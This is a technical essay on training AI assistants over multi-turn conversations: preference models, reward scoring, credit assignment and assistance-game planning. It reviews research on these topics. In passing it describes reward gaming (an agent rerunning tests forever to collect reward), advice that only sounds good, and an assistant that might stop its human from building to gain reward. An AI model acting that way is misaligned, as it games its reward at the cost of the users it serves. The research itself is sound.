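| What the best continuation would achieve | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A rater who imagines the best continuation would teach the model to ask questions. But if training covered only the opening reply, the model would still ignore the users' answers, and users would get 0.5 instead of 0.6.

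To see why this is hard to escape, suppose the model asks with probability $p$ and otherwise does A. After asking, it follows the answer with probability $u$ and otherwise does A. Its expected reward is

$$J=0.6+p\,(0.4u-0.1).$$

Asking more often lowers $J$ while $u$ is below 0.25. Using answers better raises $J$ at a rate of $0.4p$, which is close to zero if the model rarely asks. Training on the final outcome therefore first discourages the model from asking questions, which then leaves it few chances to learn how to use the answers.

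*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in real training and proves a general version. When an agent is poor at both asking questions and using the answers, its questions improve at most in proportion to how well it uses answers, and its use of answers also improves slowly. In one test, MediQ, an agent questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41% to 61%. When the researchers replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown", accuracy still rose from 30.5% to 55.5%, so the model had mostly become better at guessing from the opening description.

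### One step of policy improvement

One-shot training on accurate, far-sighted ratings of the present model is still useful. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) shows that it amounts to one step of policy improvement, a standard procedure in reinforcement learning. If a new policy scores at least as well as the old one under $Q_\pi$ in every state, its total reward from every starting state is at least as high. This is because using the new policy for one turn and the old one afterwards is, by assumption, no worse than using the old policy throughout. Using the new policy for the second turn too is again no worse, whatever state the first turn led to, and the same argument applies to each later turn until the conversation ends.

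The theorem guarantees that the new policy is no worse than the old one, but not that one step finds the best policy. In the example, the best opening reply under $Q_\pi$ is still A. Once the user has answered, however, making the edit they named is worth 1 and making the other is worth 0. So after a round of training on both turns, the model doesn't yet ask, but it would use an answer if it had one. Asking is now worth 0.9, so a second round teaches the model to ask. With exact scores and exact optimisation in every state, a conversation of $H$ turns needs at most $H$ rounds, because the first round corrects the last turn, the second corrects the one before it, and so on.

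The second round works only if someone rescores the opening replies, because the question's old score is still 0.5. The first round also needs examples of what happens after a question, but the model generating them tends not to ask. Jiang and colleagues discuss this coverage problem. If a model nearly always gives the same reply, its conversations provide little evidence about the value of any other. They suggest prompting the model to vary, for example, its tone or the length of its replies, but the developers must then correct for the data having come from a different policy.

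Existing dialogues are an easier source of later turns. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes a common practice in which developers treat everything before the final reply as a fixed prompt and train only on that reply. This could teach the coding agent to use answers, if the dialogues contain any. But it doesn't train the decision to ask, and the new model's conversations may look quite different from those it was trained on.

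More rounds don't always help either. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated DPO, in which each round's model generates the next round's replies. In one example, there is a single turn with two possible replies, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, training remains well short of the optimum for at least $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 when $\beta=0.01$. To fix this, the paper adds a term to the DPO loss that pushes the policy away from the reference model's usual replies. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues) has a more encouraging result for whole conversations. If each update uses the current policy's regularised action values, then after $t$ updates the policy's KL divergence from the optimum is bounded by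 a quantity proportional to $1/t$. But this assumes the action values are available, and a model that never asks questions has no data on them.

In Zou and colleagues' experiments, algorithms that sample several conversations for each update could still get stuck, but feedback on individual steps helped. The researchers marked whether each question drew out new information and whether the agent's confidence then moved towards the truth, and used these marks to redistribute credit within a conversation. In a task about inferring a user's preferences, ordinary training of a Qwen model reached a success rate of 18%. Marking only the questions raised this to 32%, and also marking the use of answers raised it to 80%. With a Llama model, marking only the questions raised the rate from 11% to 73%.

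There is one setting in which developers can skip the repeated rounds. If nothing outside the model's control is random, Zhou and colleagues show that $Q^*$ can be calculated from the reference model's own attempts:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\text{total reward}/\beta}\,\big|\,s,a\big].$$

This average gives extra weight to the attempts that went well, which is correct when the model can choose to repeat them. It can do so when writing a single reply, because it chooses each token, but not in a conversation, because it can't choose what the user wants. With $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model from the first example, the formula gives doing A a value of 0.95, as if the agent could choose to be right, and asking a value of 0.89. The true value of A is 0.6, so the formula ranks A above asking when asking is better. Xie and colleagues believe that unmodified DPO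 is unsuitable for problems with random transitions for a related reason.

### When short-sighted help is enough

An assistant can sometimes do nearly as well as possible without looking ahead. The main evidence is Fern and colleagues' analysis of the assistant described earlier, which always makes the offer most likely to be useful now. When there are 16 equally likely folders, the user rejects at most four of its offers.

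The average is often much lower. Fern and colleagues prove that the expected number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, $-\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g)$, which measures the initial uncertainty about the goal. If one folder has a 90% chance and the other 15 share the rest equally, the bound falls from 4 to 0.86. If the assistant starts with the wrong probabilities, the bound increases by the KL divergence between the true distribution and the assumed one. An assistant that has no information about the user's habits can treat all goals as equally likely and still be sure of at most $\log_2|G|$ rejections, where $|G|$ is the number of goals. Planning can't improve greatly on this in general, because in some problems every assistant's expected number of rejections is at least half of $\log_2|G|$.

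The short-sighted assistant is exactly optimal when the user has only one acceptable next action for each goal and situation. The user then does the same thing whatever the assistant offers, so the offer affects neither the later state nor what the assistant learns, and the two framings agree. If the user has several acceptable actions, an offer can influence which one they take, and therefore how much their action reveals. For example, the user will always accept an offer that suits every goal, but the assistant may learn nothing from it.

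These results still require a competent user and harmless offers. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), who gave the first version of the bounds in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, describe them as confined to "unobtrusively assisting a competent agent". Even under these conditions, finding the exact optimum is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known or expected. The hard cases are rather artificial, with users who reveal almost nothing about their goals until it is too late to help.

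Fern and colleagues also tested short-sighted assistants on 12 computer science students. In one game, the assistant opened doors for a player walking to a goal hidden from the assistant. It saved 51% to 55% of the player's actions, compared with 78% for an assistant that knew the goal. The researchers then used simulated players to measure the benefit of looking ahead.

| Task | Actions saved without look-ahead | Actions saved with the deepest look-ahead | Computing time per action |
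|---|---|---|---|
| Opening doors | 54% | 62% | 0.03 s, rising to 2.6 s |
| Cooking | 64% | 65% | 0.01 s, rising to 1.0 s |

Planning ahead brought a modest gain in the first task and no significant gain in the second. Updating the belief took less computation than planning and also helped. When an assistant for finding folders revised its suggestions after each click, the average number of clicks fell from 1.32 to 1.23.

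None of these assistants could ask a question, and the researchers barred the cooking assistant from pouring ingredients because pouring is irreversible. The tests therefore left out the two kinds of action where planning ahead mattered most in the previous section. In harder problems, Fern and colleagues use a rule that values each action as if all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after it. For the coding agent, this rule values asking at 0.9 and waiting at 1, because it treats the developer's goal as certain to become clear either way. Waiting is sensible if the developer is working and will soon reveal what they want, but if the developer is waiting for the agent, neither of them does anything.

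Negotiation is a harder test, because each offer affects what the other side does next. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to negotiate with a fixed copy of itself over four rounds of 400 conversations each. One version optimised each reply for its immediate reward. The other used the same single-turn training method, but with an estimate of $Q_\pi$ as the reward. The scores below combine the quality of the final deal with how quickly the model reached it.

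| Negotiation | Before training | Immediate reward | Estimated action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing items with private values | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer with five issues | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project with five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

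Short-sighted training achieved nearly all of the gain when price was the only issue, and did just as well in the negotiation over camping supplies. It did clearly worse in dividing items and in the five-issue project. The differences for splitting money and the job offer are less certain because each method had only three training runs. The models trained on action values revealed their priorities less often in some of the harder negotiations, and conceded minor issues to gain on major ones. Such a concession brings no immediate reward, so only a score that includes later turns can favour it.

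### Does the sequential view explain anything?

If one-shot training counts as sequentially optimal whenever the reward is right, a sceptic might say that the sequential view can explain any result. Whether or not a trained model asks a question, someone could explain its choice afterwards by how much future benefit the reward assigned to asking. A result from Rafailov and colleagues seems to support this objection. They prove that if each token counts as an action, every language model is optimal for some reward, and the raw scores it assigns to possible next tokens are the action values. This is true even of a model that always makes the wrong edit, so being optimal for some reward doesn't show that a model is useful.

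The sceptic is right about that, but the sequential view is still useful because developers who adopt it have to state assumptions they could otherwise leave out. Knox and colleagues point out that when people compare single replies, the fitted function is the same whatever the discount factor $\gamma$. Developers who treat it as a reward and optimise each reply separately have in effect set $\gamma=0$, a choice that Knox and colleagues call "unexplained" for chatbots that hold long conversations. Developers who treat it as an optimal advantage don't need to choose $\gamma$, but they have to assume that raters judge by regret, an assumption they can test on preference data.

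The two interpretations lead to the same training code for single replies, but they differ if someone later adds up the scores over a conversation. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. Raising every score by 0.2 doesn't change which reply is best, but it gives an agent that maximises the total a reason to prolong the conversation, while lowering every score by the same amount gives it a reason to stop early. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations comparing the two uses of the fitted function. Performance differed in 75 of them, and in 73 of those a bias towards continuing or stopping correctly predicted which use did better.

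The same scrutiny applies to short-sighted assistance, which has the condition that unhelpful offers do no harm. This roughly holds for a coding agent that only suggests edits, but not for one that can change the live system, even if both use the same language model and learned from the same ratings.

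## What should a reward model score?

Raters can compare single replies easily, but to judge them properly they must predict what each one leads to. AI developers can make that easier by showing raters more of the interaction. In the export example, the agent might ask which date format the team uses, read the answer and then edit the code. A reward model could score the final edit, each of the agent's turns, the whole conversation, or only whether the edit is the one the developer wanted.

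| What the reward model scores | Chance of preferring the first item | Labels for a ten-turn conversation | Steps that the label informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply | $\sigma(r(s,y)-r(s,y'))$ | One comparison of two replies | Only the last |
| Each turn | The same formula at every turn | Ten comparisons of two replies | That turn, if the rater foresees the rest |
| Whole trajectory | $\sigma(u(\tau)-u(\tau'))$ | One comparison of two conversations | All of them together |
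| Outcome for a user with goal $g$ | $\sigma(U(\tau,g)-U(\tau',g))$ | A record of the goal and a check | All of them together |

In the first two rows, both replies follow the same history $s$. The third row is the trajectory-level Bradley–Terry model. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) defines it for two trajectories that start from the same prompt and leaves the utility $u$ open. For a mathematics problem, $u$ could be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, or it could be the lowest score of any step. The formula is the same in both cases, so choosing the formula doesn't determine what raters are comparing.

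### Summed reward or regret?

People may compare trajectories by their summed reward or, as in the example of the two walkers, by their regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the summed reward the partial return, because raters often see only a segment of a longer trajectory. For a segment $\tau$, the partial return $G$ and the regret $D$ are

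$$G(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t),\qquad D(\tau)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The chance of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is $\sigma(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))$ if people judge by partial return and $\sigma(D(\tau_2)-D(\tau_1))$ if they judge by regret.

Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape is penalized and the first car hits the wall only after its clip ends. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second clip.

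Without discounting, rearranging the definitions gives

$$G(\tau)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-V^*(s_{\text{end}})-D(\tau)+L(\tau),$$

where $L$ is luck, meaning how much better things went than the agent had reason to expect. Two complete conversations about the same request have the same starting value, and their end values are zero. For complete conversations, the two models therefore disagree only about whether raters give credit for luck.

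That disagreement matters in the export example, where asking has an expected return of 0.9 and doing A at once has an expected return of 0.6. Doing A therefore has a regret of 0.3 whatever the developer wanted, but its actual return is 1 if the developer wanted A and 0 otherwise. A rater who always prefers the higher actual return will choose A over the question 60% of the time, while a rater who goes by regret will always choose the question. So letting raters see how the conversation ended doesn't by itself correct the error that raters of single replies made earlier.

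Knox and colleagues prove that this can happen however many comparisons the developers collect. In their example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who always prefers the better outcome ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so the comparisons can't show which action is best. Comparisons by regret do show it, because they rank the decisions. The proof assumes that raters never make mistakes. Mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry formula would reveal the missing margins, as in the earlier example.

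To see which model describes people better, the researchers hired participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare short journeys by a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move had a small cost. Participants first practised driving the van. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. The prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typically giving a person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The participants also knew what every event was worth, unlike someone judging a chatbot.

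Developers can confuse regret with reward. Suppose people judge by regret, so the fitted scores are optimal advantages, but developers treat them as rewards and train an agent to maximise their sum. Knox and colleagues proved in 2023 that this does no harm if the scores are exact. The best action in every state scores 0 and the others score less, so only an optimal policy achieves the highest possible total. Learning is even faster than with the true reward, because the scores already show which action is best in each state.

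A reward model's scores contain errors, and these can bias an agent towards continuing or stopping if it adds the scores up. For example, if finishing the task scores 0.05 and rerunning the tests scores 0.02, the agent can rerun the tests forever, even though this changes nothing. Knox and colleagues reduced this problem by adding segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero for every extra step. This moved the best score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

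The opposite mistake, picking the highest-scoring action when people judge by partial return, makes an agent myopic, so the coding agent would never ask.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their instructions and the interface. A later paper, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), pursues that idea. The paper also explains that partial return remains popular, despite its poorer fit, because reward functions are simpler to learn under it and much existing research builds on it.

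### Comparing whole conversations

Lang and colleagues argue that raters should compare full conversations, because judging single turns can introduce "destructive biases". Besides the clarifying question mentioned earlier, their examples include a seller who opens with a very high price, which looks like a bad move on its own but can be part of a good bargaining strategy.

One experiment tested the idea with a teacher model and a simulated student. The student preferred a particular way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on work, which the teacher didn't know at the start. Gemini Ultra, a larger language model, supplied the preferences used for training. One version of the teacher learned from comparisons of complete lessons, and another from comparisons of single turns, for which Gemini Ultra had to estimate each turn's effect on the whole lesson. In the final evaluation, Gemini Ultra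 preferred the teacher trained on complete lessons 55% of the time with a model of 770 million parameters, and 82% of the time with one of 3 billion.

A third version tested whether the single-turn labels lacked only foresight. The researchers continued the lesson from both candidate turns and had the judge compare the endings. This label estimates the action value, so by the argument in the previous section it should be a good one. Yet with a smaller judge, the resulting teacher won only 48.5% of comparisons with the teacher trained on guessed effects, and 41% with the one trained on complete lessons. Lang and colleagues suggest that the labels became outdated because they measured how lessons went under the original teacher, which training then changed.

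Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) doesn't use a reward. It repeatedly compares the current model's conversations with one another and moves towards a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after accounting for a penalty for departing from the reference model. The better of its two variants won 71% of comparisons with the reward-based teacher at the smaller size and 86% at the larger. In a separate test on selling cars, where the sale price was the true reward, MTPO scored 58.6 when trained with a preference model. Ordinary reinforcement learning that saw the prices scored 58.4, and training on a reward model fitted to the comparisons scored 53.2.

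Language models played every role in these tests, including the judge. The tests show that comparing full conversations helps a model satisfy that judge, but they don't show how well people would cope with reading two long conversations for every label.

### Looking ahead from one turn

Another way to deal with outdated labels is to replace them after every update. *Regressing the Relative Future* introduced a method called REFUEL that does this. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ holds a conversation up to a randomly chosen turn, writes two replies to the same history, and continues from each reply to the end. An existing reward model then scores both conversations. The difference between the scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two replies' action values, since everything before them was the same. The new policy $\pi$ minimises

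$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\Big]-\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The first bracket resembles the implicit reward in DPO, with the current model as the reference.

Suppose the coding agent already uses the answers it gets. In 60% of pairs, doing A scores 0.1 more than asking, and in the other 40% it scores 0.9 less. Minimising squared error fits the average difference, which is $0.6\times 0.1-0.4\times 0.9=-0.3$, so the agent learns to ask more often. REFUEL uses the size of each score difference, which simple comparisons omit. This helps only if the reward model's scores make those sizes meaningful.

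In 2024, researchers used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. The trained model outperformed Llama-3.1-70B on long dialogues. The method needs two complete continuations for each training example but no separate critic. Its guarantee covers only policies whose conversations are included in the training data, so it has the same difficulty as other methods with a model that never asks the user questions.

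Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, labeled a first reply by what happened two turns later. They used questions that different annotators had answered differently, often because they had read the question differently. For each answer, they simulated a user who wanted it. If the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied, and the model then answered each of them separately. They preferred the first reply that led to the right answer for more users. Ties went to the direct answer, so a clarifying question was preferred only if it improved the result.

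In the export example, the method would simulate one user for each edit. Doing A satisfies one of the two users, while asking can satisfy both, so asking scores higher. A vote among individual raters failed here, but this method works because it averages over users before it compares replies.

Across three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these labels improved F1, a measure of how well the answers matched what users expected, by 4% to 5% over standard labels. They also made the models about 3% more accurate at deciding when a question was necessary. The users' replies came from language models that had access to the expected answer, so Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if it contained that answer.

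Some consequences appear only after the conversation has ended. If the coding agent restores the old date format, the developer may be pleased until another team's import fails the following week. *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, therefore shows evaluators a simulated future before they give feedback. In three tasks in which a model acted as a consultant, and in experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than training on immediate feedback, and users remained satisfied. It also reduces the reward for advice that only sounds good. Its main limitation is that one simple prediction may miss a long chain of causes. For example, the simulation won't include the failed import if the simulator has no information that another team imports the file.

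### Dividing credit between steps

A score for a whole trajectory doesn't show which steps raised or lowered it, but this isn't always a serious problem. Xiong and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems over several turns with a code interpreter, and they checked only the final answers. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set.

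A correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. To score the reasoning itself, developers can pay people to grade each step, or they can estimate a step's worth by sampling several continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. Sampling eight continuations from each of ten steps takes 80 extra runs for a single solution.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training agents, needs far fewer resources. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, based on that attempt's outcome minus the group's average. If the coding agent asks the right question but then gets the edit wrong, the question is penalized as much as the edit.

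With enough attempts these errors average out, but long tasks need many more attempts. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the fact that each action's credit depends on every random choice after it, and that the group average reflects the agent's chance of success only at the start. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time overall, but 90% of the time after a search that finds the right document. Every action after such a search then receives an average credit of +0.4, even if it contributes nothing. The extra noise grows with the square of the gap between the two success rates.

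Their remedy starts from hindsight. Among the attempts that succeeded, they look at how often the agent took a given action compared with how often it takes that action in general. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}.$$

If the coding agent asks a question in 20% of attempts, which succeed 90% of the time, and does A in the rest, which succeed 60% of the time, it succeeds in 66% of attempts overall. Asking accounts for 27% of the successful attempts, which is 1.36 times its share of all attempts, so it deserves more credit than doing A.

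A language model rarely writes the same sentence twice. "Who is the president?" and "I want to know who the president is" would count as separate actions, each with almost no data. Jiang, Li and colleagues therefore place actions with similar meanings close together and compare the successful and general distributions in that space. In their experiments, this made training on long tasks more stable, and the resulting signal could train an agent even without the outcome reward.

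Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, asked how finely to divide the credit. They examined 2,048 trajectories from one search agent's training, using a critic that estimated the chance of success at every token. In the median trajectory, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in those estimates, which makes sense because new information arrives between turns. Their method passes credit back from turn to turn and then makes small adjustments between tokens. If credit shrinks by 5% at each step, 77% remains after five turns, but almost none remains after 200 tokens. The 89.5% figure comes from one critic, so it may partly reflect how that critic works.

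*BiPACE* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares steps taken in similar situations during different attempts. An earlier method, GiGPO, compared only steps at which the agent had seen exactly the same text. Early in training, 34% of its groups contained a single step, leaving nothing to compare. BiPACE groups situations by the model's internal representation of them, which cut that share to 17%. Within each group, it estimates an action's advantage as the average result of that action minus the average result of all actions. The table shows success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

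| Method | How it assigns credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A critic's estimate for each token | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| GRPO | The same for every step of an attempt | 75.2% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | Also compares steps with identical observations | 86.7% | 67.4% |
| BiPACE | Also compares similar situations, action by action | 93.5% | 71.9% |

The difference between GRPO and GiGPO is the clearest evidence here that credit for individual steps helps. Wang and colleagues trained BiPACE for longer than GiGPO at this size, so its lead is less certain. With a 7-billion-parameter model and equal training, BiPACE succeeded on 97.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO. PPO's poor result shows that finer credit helps only if the estimates are good.

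Pairwise methods have the same problem. Truong, Pandey and colleagues point out in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) that DPO on whole trajectories gives equal support to every action in the winning trajectory. They match similar steps in the winning and losing trajectories and apply the DPO loss to each pair. This provides more comparisons, but the winner's step still counts as the better one in every pair. If the winning agent made a poor search and then recovered, training will still favour that search.

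### Scoring against a hidden goal

In most of these agent tasks, a program can check success. The assistance approach also scores the final outcome, but against a goal that only the user knows. During training, the developers draw a goal $g$ from a prior, let a person or simulator with that goal talk to the agent, and have a judge who knows $g$ compute $U(\tau,g)$. The agent never sees $g$, so its expected score is an average over the goals that fit what it has observed. Ordinary preference labels don't require a prior or such a judge, because raters use their own goals.

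Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches, because their collection of expected answers serves as a prior over goals. This prior can be wrong. Only about 10% of the original training questions had more than one distinct answer, but a later project that looked specifically for ambiguity judged 56% of the questions ambiguous and found 2.6 times as many answers to those. A prior built from the original answers would often contain one goal where users have several, so asking for clarification would appear to have no value.

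Giving every listed goal equal weight causes the opposite error. If 95% of users mean A and 5% mean B, answering A directly is right 95% of the time. But if training uses one simulated user for each reading, that answer scores only 50%, and the agent learns to ask a clarifying question that 95% of users don't need.

A wrong model of how people behave can also cause errors. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does as a choice from a set of options, and interpret it with the noisily rational model described earlier. When a rater makes a comparison, the developers know the options because they showed them to the rater. For most other behaviour they have to guess the options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward less accurate.

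Suppose the agent does A while 60% sure that A is right, and the developer leaves the edit in place. The agent assumes that the developer chose between keeping the edit (worth 1 if right and −1 if wrong) and undoing it (worth 0). With $\beta=2$ in the noisily rational model, its confidence rises to 92%. But if the developer never looked at the edit, they made no such choice, and the agent's confidence should still be 60%. Sampling more conversations won't reveal this mistake if the simulated developers always look.

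## Can the sequential problem be solved in practice?

An agent could have the right score to maximize and an accurate model of its user, and still need too much computation to find a good policy. Laidlaw and colleagues give this as one of two reasons researchers had tried assistance games only on toy problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. The other is that the agent needs a good model of how people behave, which is hard to get.

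### The cost of planning for two

The assistant's plan has to cover everything the human might do. Suppose each player has three possible actions. A three-step plan then contains one opening action, three second actions (one for each action the human might have taken) and nine third actions. That makes 13 choices, so there are $3^{13}$ possible plans, or about 1.6 million. A fourth step raises the number to about $10^{19}$.

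Planning for both players is harder still. The imaginary coordinator described earlier must also choose a rule that gives the human an action for each goal. With two goals there are nine such rules, so the coordinator chooses among 27 instructions at each step instead of three actions. The number of three-step plans rises from 1.6 million to about $4\times 10^{18}$. Planning programs discard many plans early, but in hard cases too many remain to check.

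Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the planner doesn't need to search through the human's rules. It works backwards from the last step, so by the time it reaches an earlier step, it already knows how the assistant would respond to each human action. The human knows the goal, so the planner can calculate their best action directly and ignore the rest. Let $\sigma$ be a plan in which the assistant starts with action $a^A$ and follows the plan $\sigma(a^H)$ after the human does $a^H$. Its value for a human with goal $\theta$ is

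$$V_\sigma(s;\theta)=R(s;\theta)+\gamma\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^A)\,V_{\sigma(a^H)}(s';\theta).$$

The assistant then picks the plan with the highest average value under its belief about $\theta$. Malik and colleagues prove that this method still finds the optimal plan and cuts the work at each step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. In the earlier example with four actions per player and eight date formats, the planner chooses among 4 actions instead of 262,144 instructions.

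Both methods were timed on a game in which a human and a robot cook a meal from two ingredients and only the human knows the recipe.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

With a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The new update also works for imperfect humans if the planner replaces the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. Those probabilities can follow any rule that depends on the actions' values, including the noisily rational rule.

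This removes the extra computation needed to plan for the human, but the assistant still has 1.6 million possible three-step plans, and that number grows rapidly as the task gets longer. Planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, even for a single agent.

### A guaranteed 63%

If exact planning takes too much computation, the human and the assistant might learn to work together through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies this in a simpler game with many rounds. In each round, the human sees what they want in that round and takes one action, the assistant responds with one action, and both receive the same reward. No state carries over between rounds, so the players only need to learn a convention linking the human's actions to the assistant's responses.

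Even this search is large. If a developer has ten kinds of request and five short commands, and the assistant has five possible responses, there are $5^{10}\times 5^5$ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. The search becomes manageable if we treat the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response for each command. The developer knows what they want and picks the best item. Adding an item never lowers the reward, and it helps less as the menu grows. Efficient methods for problems with such diminishing returns guarantee at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible reward.

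The paper gives both players learning algorithms whose total reward after $T$ rounds falls short of 63% of the best total by an amount that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the total shortfall grows only as $T^{1/2}$, and halving the shortfall per round takes four times as many rounds.

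No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve, and few computer scientists expect it to contain all of NP. This limit applies to guarantees that cover every game, and the players may do much better in a particular one.

The guarantee has two conditions that are hard to meet with real users. First, what the human wants can change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. The paper proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist if the sequence can depend on earlier rounds. A developer who asks for bigger changes because the assistant handled the last one well breaks this condition. Second, the human must follow a learning algorithm that rarely changes strategy, so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant has more flexibility and can use many standard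 algorithms.

### One round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get an exact answer with little computation by restricting the kind of game. Their method, which they tested on the block-building game described earlier, assumes that all uncertainty about the goal disappears after the current step. It computes what a person acting alone would do for each goal, how a literal robot would respond, and which action a person who foresaw that response would choose. The robot then interprets the human's action as one chosen this way.

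The calculation needs about $|\Theta|\,|A^H|\,|A^A|$ operations, or 128 for eight goals and four actions per player. It also checks whether every goal has its own signal and whether the human can signal without loss, and it returns failure if either condition is false. A game with more goals than human actions always fails because there aren't enough signals. For example, five commands can't distinguish ten kinds of request, though a user who can type whole sentences has more signals available.

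The method depends on imagining a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. In the block game, a literal robot that never made mistakes and started with a 20% belief in the wide shape would build the tall one whatever the human did. A person who wanted the wide shape would then have no reason to prefer either opening move, so no signal could emerge. Occasional mistakes give the human a slight reason to choose one move over the other.

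Lazarski and Fernández Fisac claim that a pragmatic robot lets people get any shape, whatever the robot believed at first. This holds when the robot treats people as perfectly rational. Suppose instead that it expects everyone who wants the wide shape to start at the side, but expects a fraction $q$ of those who want the tall shape to start there by mistake. If its initial belief in the wide shape is 20%, it builds that shape after seeing a side block only if $0.2>0.8q$, so $q$ must be below 25%. If its initial belief is 1%, $q$ must be below about 1%. A robot that starts out more wrong therefore has to be more confident that people will follow the convention.

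### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up guarantees and attempted a much larger game. In it, a person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The person sees the target house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant can't see it. The grid has 1,100 locations and ten types of block (counting air), which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible targets. Each player has over 20,000 actions, although most are invalid at any moment. An action scores 1 if it brings the building one block closer to the target and −1 if it moves the building one block further away.

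The researchers fixed a model of the human, which left a single-agent POMDP, and first tried PPO, the standard algorithm. PPO built houses easily when it knew the target, but learned to do almost nothing when the target was hidden. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so it learns early that placing blocks loses points. Once it stops building, it gets no practice at working out where blocks should go. The reward is also a noisy measure of whether a decision was good. An assistant that is 60% sure of a block gains 0.2 points on average by placing it, but loses a point 40% of the time. The shared reward adds more noise because it also depends on the human's actions. Models that can't use answers learn not to ask questions for a similar reason.

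Several fixes to PPO helped a little. The best version received reward only for its own actions and an extra training signal for placing correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it may gain by stopping the human from building. Training the same network to also predict the target cut the share of the house the assistant built from 7% to 3%.

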